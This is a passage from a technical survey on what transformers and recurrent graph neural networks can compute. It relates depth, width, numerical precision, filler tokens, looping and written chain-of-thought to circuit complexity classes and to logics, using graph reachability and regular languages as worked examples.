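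This objection is correct, but the formula it relies on can be too large to write out. A directed graph with 128 numbered vertices is a table of 128² = 16,384 bits, so there are 2^16,384 such graphs, a number with 4,933 digits. The formula would have to list every one that has a path from s to t. The doubling formula handles the same graphs with seven doublings and 21 quantifiers. For bounded inputs, the limits on iteration mean that a formula must be larger or more deeply nested, and a transformer must be wider or have more layers.

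### Paying in width

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers whose depth stays fixed while their width grows with the graph. One task is to decide whether a graph is one cycle through all n vertices or two cycles of n/2 vertices each, the same kind of pair that appears in locality proofs. Two layers are enough for every n. Each input token contains one vertex's row of the adjacency matrix. Because the graph has only n edges, attention can collect all of them in the vector at a single position if the vector's length grows in proportion to n. The feedforward network at that position then computes the answer.

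General graphs can have about n² edges, which do not fit into such a vector. The paper sketches a randomised version for these graphs that first compresses each row. It succeeds with high probability and needs a width of n times a power of log n.

Both constructions move the sequential work into the small network, which can compute any function of its input under the paper's assumptions. In a standard layer, this network has only two matrices. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth model with standard layers stays in TC0 if its width grows at most polynomially and a machine with logarithmic memory can compute its weights. If TC0 ≠ L, a fixed-depth model with standard layers and weights computable in this way would need its width to grow faster than any power of n to solve reachability.

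The width needed also depends on how the input presents the graph, and it need not match how hard the query is to express in logic. FO can express "there are edges in both directions between some two vertices" with only two quantifiers. Yet Yehudai and colleagues prove, without assuming any conjecture, that when each token is a row of the adjacency matrix, the product of width, precision, heads and layers must grow at least in proportion to n to answer this query. This hardly matters on small graphs. The paper lists common graph datasets, including molecular ones, that average fewer than 40 vertices per graph, while the vectors in large language models have thousands of entries.

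### Regular languages in about 4 log n layers

Adding layers expands what a transformer can compute much more than adding width does. Merrill and Sabharwal show this first for regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. For example, a finite automaton can answer the A5 query with 60 states, one for each possible arrangement of the five objects.

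Each symbol acts as a function that takes the automaton from one state to another. The transformer combines these functions in pairs, as the circuits for the A5 query do, until one function describes the whole string. This takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds for a string of n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. In each round, the model also has to work out which positions hold the results to combine next. With separate weights in every layer, the full construction takes

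4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, and the resulting model is correct on all strings of up to n symbols. A version that repeats the same block of layers takes about twice as many, because it has to calculate the active positions again in every round. An earlier log-depth construction by Liu and colleagues relied on special position vectors and removed the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Merrill and Sabharwal's version needs neither change.

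For a model with 32 layers, the formula allows six rounds, since six take 29 layers and seven take 33. Six rounds cover strings of up to 2⁶ = 64 symbols. The paper's introduction gives 107 instead, which comes from solving 4 log₂ n + 5 = 32 without rounding log₂ n = 6.75 up to a whole number of rounds. A string of 107 symbols needs seven rounds and therefore 33 layers, one more than the model has. The paper also states a closed formula, 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 for d layers, which allows for the worst case of rounding and gives only 54.

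The introduction's figure of 440,000 symbols for 80 layers has the same problem. Eighteen rounds fit into 80 layers and cover 2¹⁸ = 262,144 symbols, which is still about the length of the 256k context window.

These lengths are guarantees for one construction, and a better one might handle longer inputs with the same depth. Even at 64 symbols, the 29-layer model would be right on all of the roughly 6 × 10¹¹³ possible lists of permutations from A5, far more than a lookup table could store.

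### Reachability by alternating two relations

For reachability, Merrill and Sabharwal turn the doubling rule into layers. The input consists of the n² entries of the adjacency matrix, then n³ filler tokens, then s and t, each written as a row of repeated tokens. Every matrix position stands for a pair of vertices (i, j), and every filler token stands for a triple (i, k, j). The model computes two series of relations:

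B₀(i, j) ⇔ E(i, j) ∨ i = j

C_{r+1}(i, k, j) ⇔ B_r(i, k) ∧ B_r(k, j)

B_{r+1}(i, j) ⇔ ∃k C_{r+1}(i, k, j)

B_r(i, j) holds when a path of at most 2^r edges leads from i to j. C_{r+1}(i, k, j) holds when one path of at most 2^r edges leads from i to k and another leads from k to j.

One layer computes C by having the filler token for (i, k, j) attend to matrix positions (i, k) and (k, j) and check that both hold a 1. The next layer computes B by having matrix position (i, j) average the results of these checks over the n filler tokens (i, k, j), one for each possible midpoint k. The average is above zero exactly when both entries are 1 for at least one k, so a single attention head can evaluate the quantifier ∃k.

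Before the first round, 17 layers prepare the input. Most of them compute which pair or triple each position stands for by dividing position numbers by n and n². One last layer looks up the answer for (s, t). The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 22 for the chain a → b → c → d from the opening example. That chain also needs 64 filler tokens. The table leaves out triples whose midpoint is also an endpoint.

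| Layer | Relation | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | B₀ | the three edges, and each vertex paired with itself |
| 18 | C₁ | (a, b, c), (b, c, d) |
| 19 | B₁ | (a, c), (b, d) |
| 20 | C₂ | (a, b, d), (a, c, d) |
| 21 | B₂ | (a, d) |
| 22 | none | the last position reads B₂(a, d) and answers "yes" |

Reachability takes two layers per round, compared with four for regular languages, but it needs a larger fixed number of layers in addition to those rounds. The next table applies both formulas to the two depths.

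| | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular languages: rounds that fit | 6 | 18 |
| Regular languages: longest string | 64 | 262,144 |
| Reachability: rounds that fit | 7 | 31 |
| Reachability: largest graph | 128 vertices | about 2.1 billion vertices |
| Reachability: filler tokens for that graph | 2,097,152 | about 10²⁸ |

In practice, the number of tokens limits this construction long before depth does. A graph with 128 vertices needs 128³ filler tokens, about 2.1 million, which is more than a million-token context window can hold. The largest graph that fits has 99 vertices. It needs seven rounds, so 32 layers of an 80-layer model are enough. All 80 layers could in principle handle a graph with 2.1 billion vertices, but its adjacency matrix alone would take more than 10¹⁸ tokens.

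The construction's attention also differs from that of an ordinary language model. Some heads must work without a causal mask, because the matrix positions have to read results stored at the filler tokens, which come later in the sequence. All heads use average-hard attention.

Other constructions use fewer tokens. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) write a graph as a list of edges, with two tokens per edge and no filler. A transformer can find which vertices of an undirected graph are connected using a number of layers proportional to log D, if any two connected vertices are at most D edges apart. Its width grows like a small power of the input length. The theorem gives no explicit constants, so we can't use it to calculate how large a graph 32 layers could handle. Like Yehudai and colleagues' result, it allows the small networks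 to compute any function.

### Following a chain of k pointers

Sanford and colleagues obtain an exact layer count for a simpler iterative task, which they call k-hop induction heads. One hop starts from a token, finds the last earlier occurrence of the same token, and moves to the token right after it. Take the string

b a e b c a b e b d e a.

The last token is a. The previous a is the sixth token, so the first hop leads to the seventh token, b. The previous b is the fourth token, so the second hop leads to the fifth token, c, which is the answer for k = 2.

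Following the hops in turn takes k steps, but a masked transformer with one head per layer and constant width can do it in

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Every position can find its own first hop at the start, since the rule is the same everywhere and needs only earlier tokens. If each position stores where two hops lead, looking up the stored result at that destination gives four hops, then eight, and so on. Six layers are enough for 16 hops. In a text of a million tokens no chain can have more than a million hops, so 21 layers are enough for all of them.

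This method fails in a decoder on the sequential composition task of Chen and colleagues, because the selectors come last and earlier positions cannot work out their parts of the chain in advance. Their lower bound for that task covers only depths up to roughly log log n, which is about 4 for a million tokens and shallower than real models.

#### Evidence that log k layers are necessary

The converse for k-hop tasks depends on a conjecture about distributed computing. In the massively parallel computation model, many machines work in rounds, and each can hold only a small part of the input. In each round, a machine can compute any function of the data it holds, but it can send and receive only as much data as fits in its memory. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, if each machine's memory is at most N^δ for some fixed δ < 1, the machines need a number of rounds at least proportional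 to log N to distinguish one cycle of N vertices from two cycles of N/2 vertices each.

Sanford and colleagues prove that these machines can simulate each layer of a narrow transformer in a constant number of rounds. A narrow transformer that solved k-hop tasks with too few layers would therefore give a protocol faster than the conjecture allows. So if the conjecture holds, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k. This bound applies when k grows as a fixed power of the text length, with an exponent of at most 1/2, and the width times the number of heads stays well below k.

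The conjecture restricts communication but not computation, so the bound applies even if the small networks can compute any function. The bound does depend on the vectors being narrow. In the two-layer construction of Yehudai and colleagues, a vector can hold the whole graph, so one machine can solve the problem alone. The bound also has no explicit constant, so it does not prove, for example, that 16 hops need six layers.

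Whether k-hop reasoning needs more layers as k grows is an open question unless we assume a conjecture. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that existing proofs for models with several layers either restrict the attention patterns or use a more complicated task, as Chen and colleagues do. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a related k-hop task does need more layers as k grows. In this task, the entities are the numbers 1 to 5 and each relation is a permutation from A5. Following a chain of k relations from any starting number is as hard as any problem in NC1.

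### How many steps fit into L layers

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, study the same question using mechanisms that researchers have found in trained models. The model's input is a shuffled list of pairs such as (1, 2), (3, 4), (2, 3), followed by a starting number. Each pair is one step of a chain, and the model has to output the number k steps after the start.

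The analysis assumes that information moves by fixed rules. In the first layer, the second token of each pair copies the first, so that one position holds the whole pair. In every later layer, a position may collect everything held at earlier positions with which it shares a number. How much it collects depends on the order of the pairs:

- In the order (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), the position holding (2, 3) comes after (1, 2) but before (3, 4). It can extend its piece of the chain at one end only, so pieces double in length with each layer.
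- In the order (1, 2), (3, 4), (2, 3), the same position comes after both neighbours and can extend its piece at both ends, so pieces can triple.

Under these rules, a model with L layers can always take 2^(L−1) − 1 steps, and it can take (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in the most favourable order. The second number is only about half of 3^(L−1) because the parts of the chain before the starting number do not help.

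| Layers | Steps possible in any order | Steps possible in the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 31 | 121 |

The middle column agrees exactly with the k-hop theorem, since ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 ≤ L holds for all k up to 2^(L−1) − 1. The upper limit is weaker evidence because it applies only to models that follow these rules, and a transformer with other weights might move information differently.

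The rules also require wide vectors, because each position collects every number in its piece of the chain, while the k-hop construction stores only a destination. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models on three-step chains and found test accuracies of 9.6% with vectors of 64 entries, 72.2% with 256 and 99.6% with 512. Consistent with the analysis, accuracy fell to 46.1% on four-step chains, which the rules allow only in some orders, and to 25.1% on five-step chains, which they never allow. That 25.1% must come from something outside the rules, perhaps guessing among the numbers in the list.

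### Telling positions apart

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need numbers whose bit count grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the text. Real models store numbers in 8, 16 or 32 bits, however long the text is. The constructions use these numbers to identify positions and to count, and a fixed format affects those two uses very differently.

To give n positions different vectors, a model needs at least log₂ n bits per vector. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a condition on width times precision, because the bits can come from many coarse numbers or a few fine ones. A million positions require 20 bits. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536, more than 3,000 times as many. Real models therefore have more than enough bits to identify every position in their context window. Distinct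 vectors run out only in a theory that keeps both width and precision fixed while the text grows without limit, and for vectors of this size that would happen after 2^65,536 tokens.

### What real number formats can count

Counting depends on the precision of individual numbers. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) describes a floating-point number as having the form ±1.μ × 2^e, where the mantissa μ is a string of m bits. The leading 1 brings the total to m + 1 significant bits, so the format can represent every whole number up to 2^(m+1), but not 2^(m+1) + 1.

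| Format | Bits in the mantissa | Counts exactly up to |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, E5M2 | 2 | 8 |
| 8-bit, E4M3 | 3 | 16 |
| bf16 (16 bits) | 7 | 256 |
| fp16 (16 bits) | 10 | 2,048 |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 23 | 16,777,216 |

If a program repeatedly adds 1 in bf16, the total stops at 256, just as it stops at 8 with three significant bits. A million-token context has almost 4,000 times that many tokens. In fp32, the total reaches 16.8 million, enough to count every token in 16 such contexts.

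Most current hardware mixes the two. It multiplies 16-bit numbers, adds the products in 32 bits and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next step. For sums of up to about 16 million 1s, this behaves like the constant-precision model that computes each average exactly and rounds once.

Whether the model can still answer a query after that last rounding depends on the values that the head averages. Suppose a head averages over a string of a million bits, with the value 1 for each one and 0 for each zero. In bf16, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039. Every string with between 499,024 and 501,953 ones therefore gives exactly 0.5 after rounding, and the rounded average does not show which symbol is in the majority. If each zero has the value −1 instead, the average is positive exactly when there are more ones. Floating-point numbers are very finely spaced near zero, so if the head adds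 in 32 bits, bf16 output is precise enough for majority. Even a lead of two symbols gives a nonzero output of about 0.000002.

A single bf16 number can't represent every possible count of ones in a string of a million bits, because the count can be anything from 0 to 1,000,000 and the format has only 65,536 different bit patterns. The model can still compute parity by using two extra layers. The first layer finds the parity of each block of 256 tokens, the second combines 256 blocks, and the third combines 256 of the larger blocks. Three layers cover 256³ tokens, or 16.8 million, and no head has to count past 256. Low precision is known to rule out parity only when the text can grow without limit.

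One bit of precision can determine whether a one-layer transformer can check that two strings of bits are equal. Chakrabarti and colleagues show this for fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. For every p, they give a way of presenting the input for which p bits of precision are enough to compare strings of 2p − 1 bits, but p − 1 bits are not. With eight-bit numbers, for example, a model can compare two 15-bit strings, but with seven-bit numbers it cannot. The impossibility proof uses the same kind of communication argument as the bounds on function composition.

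The paper suggests that this helps explain why models lose accuracy when engineers reduce their numerical precision. It cites a version of BERT, an early transformer, whose average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06% to 79.61% after conversion to 8 bits. But BERT has many layers and heads, and those tasks involve comparing meanings more than checking whether strings are identical, so the theorem is at most a partial explanation.

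Low precision in a transformer's weights limits it less than low precision in the vectors it computes. Svete and colleagues point out that the constructions that reach TC0 need growing precision only for the numbers a model computes as it runs. Storing the trained weights in fewer bits, as developers often do, does not by itself remove the ability to count.

### Which idealisation is closer to practice

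Constant precision describes the hardware correctly, since the number of bits does not change with the text. But its theorems depend on what happens once sums stop growing or attention weights round to zero. With 32-bit sums, counting stays exact up to 16.8 million tokens. An attention weight of 1/n does not round to zero for any real text, because fp32 and bf16 can both represent positive numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸. Up to a million tokens, the 24 significant bits of fp32 exceed the 20 that log precision would provide. Log precision therefore better describes what an attention head can add up at current context lengths, while constant precision better describes a single bf16 entry passed between layers, which cannot hold exact counts above 256.

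The theorems for log precision have very large hidden constants. They assume that a vector has c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text and c stays fixed as n grows. For a vector of 65,536 bits and a text of a million tokens, c is about 3,300. The translation into FO(M) replaces parts of each layer with lookup tables of n^c rows, which here means 2^65,536 rows. That size is polynomial in n, but no one could build such a table. Ordinary arithmetic circuits for the same calculations are vastly smaller, although they need more depth for each layer.

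The comparison with logic is also less informative when the context window and number format are fixed, because FO, FO(M) and FO(LFP) can all define every query on inputs of bounded length. The proved or conjectured gaps between these logics therefore imply nothing directly about what a 32-layer model can compute on a million tokens. The number of rounds a method needs still matters. Reachability by doubling takes seven rounds on 128 vertices, whether in a formula, on a parallel machine or in a transformer, and the transformer needs enough layers to carry them out. The best known methods for alternating reachability and Horn satisfiability can need about n rounds, so even 80 layers could be too few for inputs that easily fit into the context window.

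## What loops, filler tokens and written reasoning add in theory

If fixed-depth transformers fail at reachability because they lack iteration, filler tokens should not help, since they add only room for parallel work, but loops should, since they repeat layers. Written reasoning adds whole passes through the model, but each pass carries only one token forward.

### Filler tokens as variables

An attention layer makes about n² comparisons between positions in a text of n tokens, but a formula with three variables has n³ possible choices of values. To handle such formulas, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, append n^k filler tokens, one for each way to choose the values of k variables. At each filler token, the transformer computes the corresponding choice by dividing the token's position number by powers of n. It then computes whether each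 part of the formula is true under that choice, starting with the innermost part.

The formula ∃k ∃ℓ (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k) means "some b comes before an a". For the string aba, nine filler tokens stand for the nine pairs of positions (k, ℓ).

- The part without quantifiers is true only at (3, 2), because position 3 has an a and position 2 has a b.
- For ∃ℓ, each filler token averages over the three tokens with the same k. The average is 1/3 for k = 3 and 0 otherwise, so this part is true at (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3).
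- For ∃k, each filler token averages over the three tokens with the same ℓ. The average is now 1/3 everywhere, so the formula is true.

An average over n truth values is either 0 or at least 1/n, so the model evaluates ∃ by comparing the average with a threshold of 1/(2n). The threshold is 1 − 1/(2n) for ∀ and 1/2 for majority. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, and the number of filler tokens depends on how many variables it uses. Immerman's parallel machine divides the work in the same way, with one processor for each choice of values.

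With polynomially many filler tokens, fixed-depth transformers with log precision and average-hard attention therefore compute everything in FO(M), using the same weights for all input lengths. They cannot compute anything more, because a text of n + n^k tokens still has polynomial length, so circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can still simulate the pass. FO(M) is thus exactly what these transformers can compute, and they can solve reachability only if TC0 = NL. This also takes many filler tokens, since a formula with three variables needs a billion of them on a text of 1,000 tokens.

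Filler tokens can also compensate for the causal mask. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a masked model with ℓ layers can imitate an unmasked one with the same number of layers if it has ℓ · n filler tokens. These form ℓ blocks of n tokens, and each block can attend to the whole previous block because it lies to the left. The lower bound for sequential function composition relied on the mask to stop the table tokens from attending to the selectors. Later blocks of filler tokens can attend to both, so the bound does not carry over to models with this many filler tokens.

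London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, build circuits directly from filler tokens. Some tokens represent gates, others represent the wires between them, and the position vectors encode which gates each wire connects. One layer copies values to the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so every two layers carry out one level of the circuit. With constant precision and vectors whose length grows in proportion to log n, these transformers compute exactly the functions in AC0.

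At constant precision, filler tokens provably add power. Without them, circuits whose size is at most some fixed power of n can simulate the model, but AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. The proof lets the weights differ arbitrarily between input lengths. If a simple procedure must generate the weights, London and Kanade prove a gain only when two models have the same fixed number of layers and one has more than polynomially many filler tokens.

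Filler tokens do not replace layers. For any fixed number of layers, a constant-precision transformer with some larger fixed number can solve problems that the shallower one cannot, even if both have polynomially many filler tokens.

### Loops as repeated quantifier blocks

AC^d and TC^d are the classes of problems that polynomial-size circuits solve in depth proportional to (log n)^d, using the gates of AC0 and TC0 respectively. Svete and colleagues find that when a transformer has polynomially many filler tokens, only its precision and the number of times it repeats its layers determine what it can compute.

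| Repetitions of the block | Constant precision | Log precision or higher | Corresponding logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed number | AC0 | TC0 | FO; FO(M) |
| log n | AC1 | TC1 | FO[log n]; the same with majority |
| (log n)^d, for any d ≥ 1 | AC^d | TC^d | FO[(log n)^d]; the same with majority |

Softmax and average-hard attention give the same entries, but the softmax results allow different weights for each input length, chosen by a machine with logarithmic memory. The exact match for a single set of weights assumes average-hard attention. Wider vectors add nothing once each vector has enough bits to identify its position. Precision beyond log n bits also adds nothing.

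For constant precision and at least log n repetitions, the match with FO[t(n)] is exact. Each loop evaluates one copy of the quantifier block, up to a constant factor, and each filler token represents one assignment of values to the variables. With log precision, the block may also contain majority quantifiers.

The first row matches less closely at constant precision. Because the weights may depend on the input length, the transformers correspond to FO with any relation on positions that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute, which may include more than order and arithmetic. Immerman's theorem also covers any polynomial number of repetitions, while the table covers only powers of log n.

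Merrill and Sabharwal prove the log-precision entries for loops in stages, starting from reachability:

- A model with log n loops can solve reachability by doubling, as in the layer counts given earlier.
- A first-order formula can translate any problem in NL into a reachability problem. A fixed-depth model with filler tokens can evaluate that formula, so adding the loops for reachability gives a model for every problem in NL.
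- The model can therefore also carry out any translation that needs only logarithmic memory. One such translation turns a problem in TC^d into the task of evaluating a given circuit of depth (log n)^d.
- Loops evaluate that circuit level by level.

Conversely, a TC0 circuit can simulate one pass through the block, and stacking (log n)^d copies of it gives a TC^d circuit.

The table also separates the effects of iteration and counting. A small circuit of and/or/not gates with depth proportional to log n can replace each majority gate, so TC^d ⊆ AC^(d+1). A model with constant precision can therefore compensate with at most log n times as many loops. Extra precision does not make up for missing loops in the same way, because a fixed-depth model stays in TC0 even with polynomial precision. If TC0 ≠ TC1, as most complexity theorists expect, such a model needs more depth to solve every problem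 in TC1.

As d grows, both columns approach NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. Merrill and Sabharwal note that these models cannot solve Horn satisfiability, circuit evaluation or any other P-complete problem unless NC = P.

Looped transformers can also solve graph reachability without the large number of filler tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a construction with a single layer and one attention head that needs logarithmically many loops. Each of n tokens has a vector of 2n entries, half of which store one row of a table of known paths. In every loop, attention joins pairs of known paths, and a threshold turns the results back into zeros and ones. The layer's feedforward network also inserts edges stored in the weights, so the model can combine facts from its prompt with facts from its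 training.

However, the weights depend on the number of vertices, and a threshold replaces the usual rescaling of vectors.

### Why a written token is not a loop

A transformer that writes about log n tokens before answering makes about as many sequential passes as one that loops its layers log n times. Yet Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the model writing tokens remains in TC0, while the looped model can solve graph reachability.

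The reason is that there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to try them all side by side. If each token is one of two symbols, a chain of log₂ n tokens has only 2^(log₂ n) = n possible forms. For each chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether every token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. A larger vocabulary of V tokens gives n^(log₂ V) chains, which is still polynomial in n because V is fixed.

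This trick fails for loops because each loop passes on far more information than a written token does. On a graph with 128 vertices, one round of doubling updates a table of 16,384 bits, and the next round can read all of it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, so seven tokens carry less than 117 bits. The model cannot pass on more than this because the causal mask keeps the vectors at earlier positions from depending on later tokens. Each new pass can therefore use only what it can compute from the prompt and the tokens written so far.

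With more tokens, the model can search the graph. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes such a search in an abstract model that limits how much information each step can read. For each vertex it visits, the model writes one token to fetch it and n tokens to record which vertices it can go to next. The table compares the three methods on 128 vertices.

| Method | Sequential steps | Size of the workspace |
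|---|---|---|
| loops with filler tokens | 7 loops of two layers, plus 18 other layers | about 2.1 million filler tokens |
| loops with wide vectors | logarithmically many loops of one layer | 128 vectors of 256 entries |
| written search | up to about 16,500 tokens, each a full pass | the prompt and the written tokens |

The written search takes far more sequential steps than the filler-token construction but needs much less space. A chain of 16,500 tokens fits in a current model's context window.

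Whether reachability needs such a long chain depends on the type of attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that models with unique hard attention must write a number of tokens at least proportional to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of vertices. Breadth-first search achieves this bound, which is about the length of the edge list with vertex names in binary. The proof encodes parity as a graph, so it doesn't rely on a conjecture.

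But TC0 circuits can solve reachability on the graphs in that proof by counting. The lower bound therefore holds because hard attention cannot count, and it does not show that a model able to average needs as many tokens.

### Polynomially many written tokens

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers with log precision and average-hard attention solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written tokens may grow as any polynomial in n. On ordered structures, these are the problems expressible in FO(LFP).

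One direction is simple, since a polynomial number of passes, each taking polynomial time, takes polynomial time in total. For the other, the model has to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it writes, and the direction in which the head moves. The difficulty is finding the symbol now under the head, because the text contains a history of changes and no current copy of the tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the solution:

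- Add up all moves so far to find the position of the head. After right, right and left, it is one cell to the right of the start.
- Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
- Copy the symbol that the machine wrote there. If there was no such step, the cell still has its original content.

Attention computes averages, so after t steps the model has the position z only as the fraction z/t, and the same position gives different fractions at different times. Rescaling the vector (z/t, 1/t, −z/t, −1/t) to a fixed length removes t, because the vector's direction depends only on z. The dot product of two rescaled vectors is largest when their positions are equal, which lets attention find the right step.

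Written tokens can also build up a least fixed point. In Horn satisfiability, the model can write one newly derived statement at a time. Each pass only has to find a rule whose premises are all facts or already in the chain and whose conclusion is neither, a condition that first-order logic can express. With n statements, the chain has at most n entries. A round of FO(LFP) adds all the new statements at once, so it may take fewer rounds than the chain has entries, but both reach the same set.

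*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result at constant precision. A model with vectors of about log n entries can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. A linear number of tokens is therefore enough for every regular language, including the A5 query, where the model can write the arrangement of the five objects after each shuffle. With only about log n tokens, the model remains in AC0.

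Li and colleagues allow different weights for every input length, so with polynomially many tokens their models match polynomial-size circuit families, which compute more than P. The match with P in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* uses one set of weights for all input lengths.

### Circuit depth, circuit size and chance

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares loops and written tokens on the same computations. It represents a computation as a loop-free network of simple operations, like a circuit. A looped model can carry out all the operations on one level at once, so the number of loops grows with the number of levels. A model that writes its steps carries out one operation per token, so the number of tokens grows with the number of operations. Combining 1,000 permutations in pairs, for example, takes 999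 operations on 10 levels.

For k ≥ 1, Xu and Sato show that transformers with (log n)^k loops compute exactly TC^k at log precision, using vectors of polynomial length instead of filler tokens. A transformer that writes (log n)^k tokens instead of looping stays within TC^(k−1). To prove this, they cut the chain into (log n)^(k−1) pieces of log n tokens each. A TC^0 circuit can simulate each piece by trying every possible sequence of log n tokens, and stacking these circuits gives the bound. For a text of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 and (log₂ n)² is about 400, so up to constant factors, a transformer can compute no more with 400 written tokens than with 20 loops. To conclude from this that loops are strictly stronger, one would also need TC^(k−1) ≠ TC^k, which nobody has proved.

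The same classes apply to models that feed their final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows that such a model can solve reachability efficiently because one vector can represent several partial searches at once. The important factor is therefore how much information each step passes on, not whether the model repeats its layers on the same positions or adds new ones.

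The number of steps does not measure total work, because a loop recomputes the vectors at every position, while writing a token reuses stored results from earlier positions. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take similar time on current hardware, because writing tokens leaves much of a processor idle while it waits for memory.

For yes/no questions without randomness, loops can compute anything that written tokens can, in the same number of steps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a simulation in which each loop updates only the position where the next token would go.

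Written reasoning may have an advantage when a model picks its tokens at random. Xu and Sato study how to estimate the number of solutions to a problem, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. For some of these problems, researchers know fast randomised methods but no equally good deterministic ones. If no such deterministic methods exist, models that sample their written tokens can produce estimates that looped models cannot, because looping is deterministic. This advantage would come from randomness, so it does not show that written tokens provide more iteration.

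### Exchanging written tokens for loops

A model can also combine the two methods by running several loops before it writes each token. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that L loops per token can reduce both the number of written tokens and the required context window by a factor of L. With L = 8, a chain of 8,000 tokens could shrink to 1,000.

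Their model imitates a machine that stores its data in queues. At each step, the machine removes one symbol from the front of every queue and adds one at the back. The looped model carries out L of these steps per token and writes down only every L-th state. Each loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens, so Zhou and Lu choose the queue lengths to ensure that every symbol is stored where the loop that uses it can read it.

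In this construction, a loop and a written token are interchangeable because the machine changes only a few symbols at each step, so a loop passes on no more information than a token does. Replacing tokens with loops means the model writes down fewer steps, but it still makes the same number of sequential steps. This is consistent with the comparison on reachability, where each loop achieves more because doubling updates the whole table of paths.

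The theorem requires that L grow no faster than a fixed root of the memory the machine uses, and that the input already be in the model's stored results in a special arrangement. Zhou and Lu do not count the computation needed to produce that arrangement or show that reading an ordinary prompt would produce it. They also suggest that the length of a written chain need not reflect how much sequential computation a model performs, which is true in their construction but which they offer only as a conjecture about practical models. Training might not find weights like those in the construction, since the text would contain only every L-th state.

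### Recurrent networks on graphs without an order

Whether loops add power to a log-precision transformer depends on unproved conjectures, but the corresponding gain is provable for graph neural networks. In these networks, the vertices are unordered, and each has a vector that it updates in rounds, using its current value and its neighbours' vectors. After r rounds, information has travelled at most r edges, so a network with a fixed number of rounds cannot determine whether a vertex can reach a distant marked vertex.

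A recurrent graph network repeats the same update as often as the graph requires. To find all vertices with a path to t, each vertex sets a bit to 1 if it is t or if an edge leads from it to a vertex whose bit is 1. In modal logic, which describes a graph from the viewpoint of one vertex, this is

μX (t ∨ ◇X).

Here ◇X means "an edge leads to some vertex in X", and μ stands for the least fixed point, as LFP does in FO(LFP).

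Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, identify logics that exactly match what recurrent graph neural networks can express. Networks with floating-point numbers match a modal logic with counting whose formulas are rules applied repeatedly. Networks with real numbers match a strictly stronger modal logic with counting that allows infinitely long formulas.

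The difference disappears for properties definable in monadic second-order logic, which is first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of vertices. *Graph neural networks and MSO* (2025) gives a second proof that, for these properties, the rule-based logic also describes networks with real numbers. Unlimited precision therefore adds no expressive power for a large family of natural graph properties, including reachability of a marked vertex.

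A recurrent network also needs a way to determine when to stop. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025) studies networks with a built-in stopping rule and relates them to modal logic with counting and fixed points. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (2026) instead uses updates that shrink the distance between any two sets of vectors to at most λ times its previous value, for a constant λ < 1. Repeating such an update always leads to the same final vectors, but more distant vertices have less effect on the result. With λ = 1/2, a mark 30 edges away can change a vertex's final vector by only about a billionth of the original difference, so the network needs enough precision to detect it.

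These networks cannot do everything that iteration makes possible, however often they repeat. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* proves that its networks give the same result for any two bisimilar vertices. Two vertices are bisimilar if they have the same label and every neighbour of either one is bisimilar to some neighbour of the other. Counting neighbours lets a network distinguish more vertices, but it does not help on unlabelled cycles.

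A message-passing network cannot distinguish the earlier example's single cycle of 64 vertices from its two cycles of 32 if all vertices start with the same vector. Each vertex then receives the same information from its two neighbours in every round, so all the vectors remain equal. FO(LFP) can distinguish the connected graph from the disconnected one, even without an order, because its fixed point can collect pairs of vertices that have a path between them. A message-passing network stores information only about single vertices, and here they all look the same. If one vertex is marked, the network can distinguish the graphs, because the mark spreads around its own cycle and any vertex it never reaches must belong to a second cycle.

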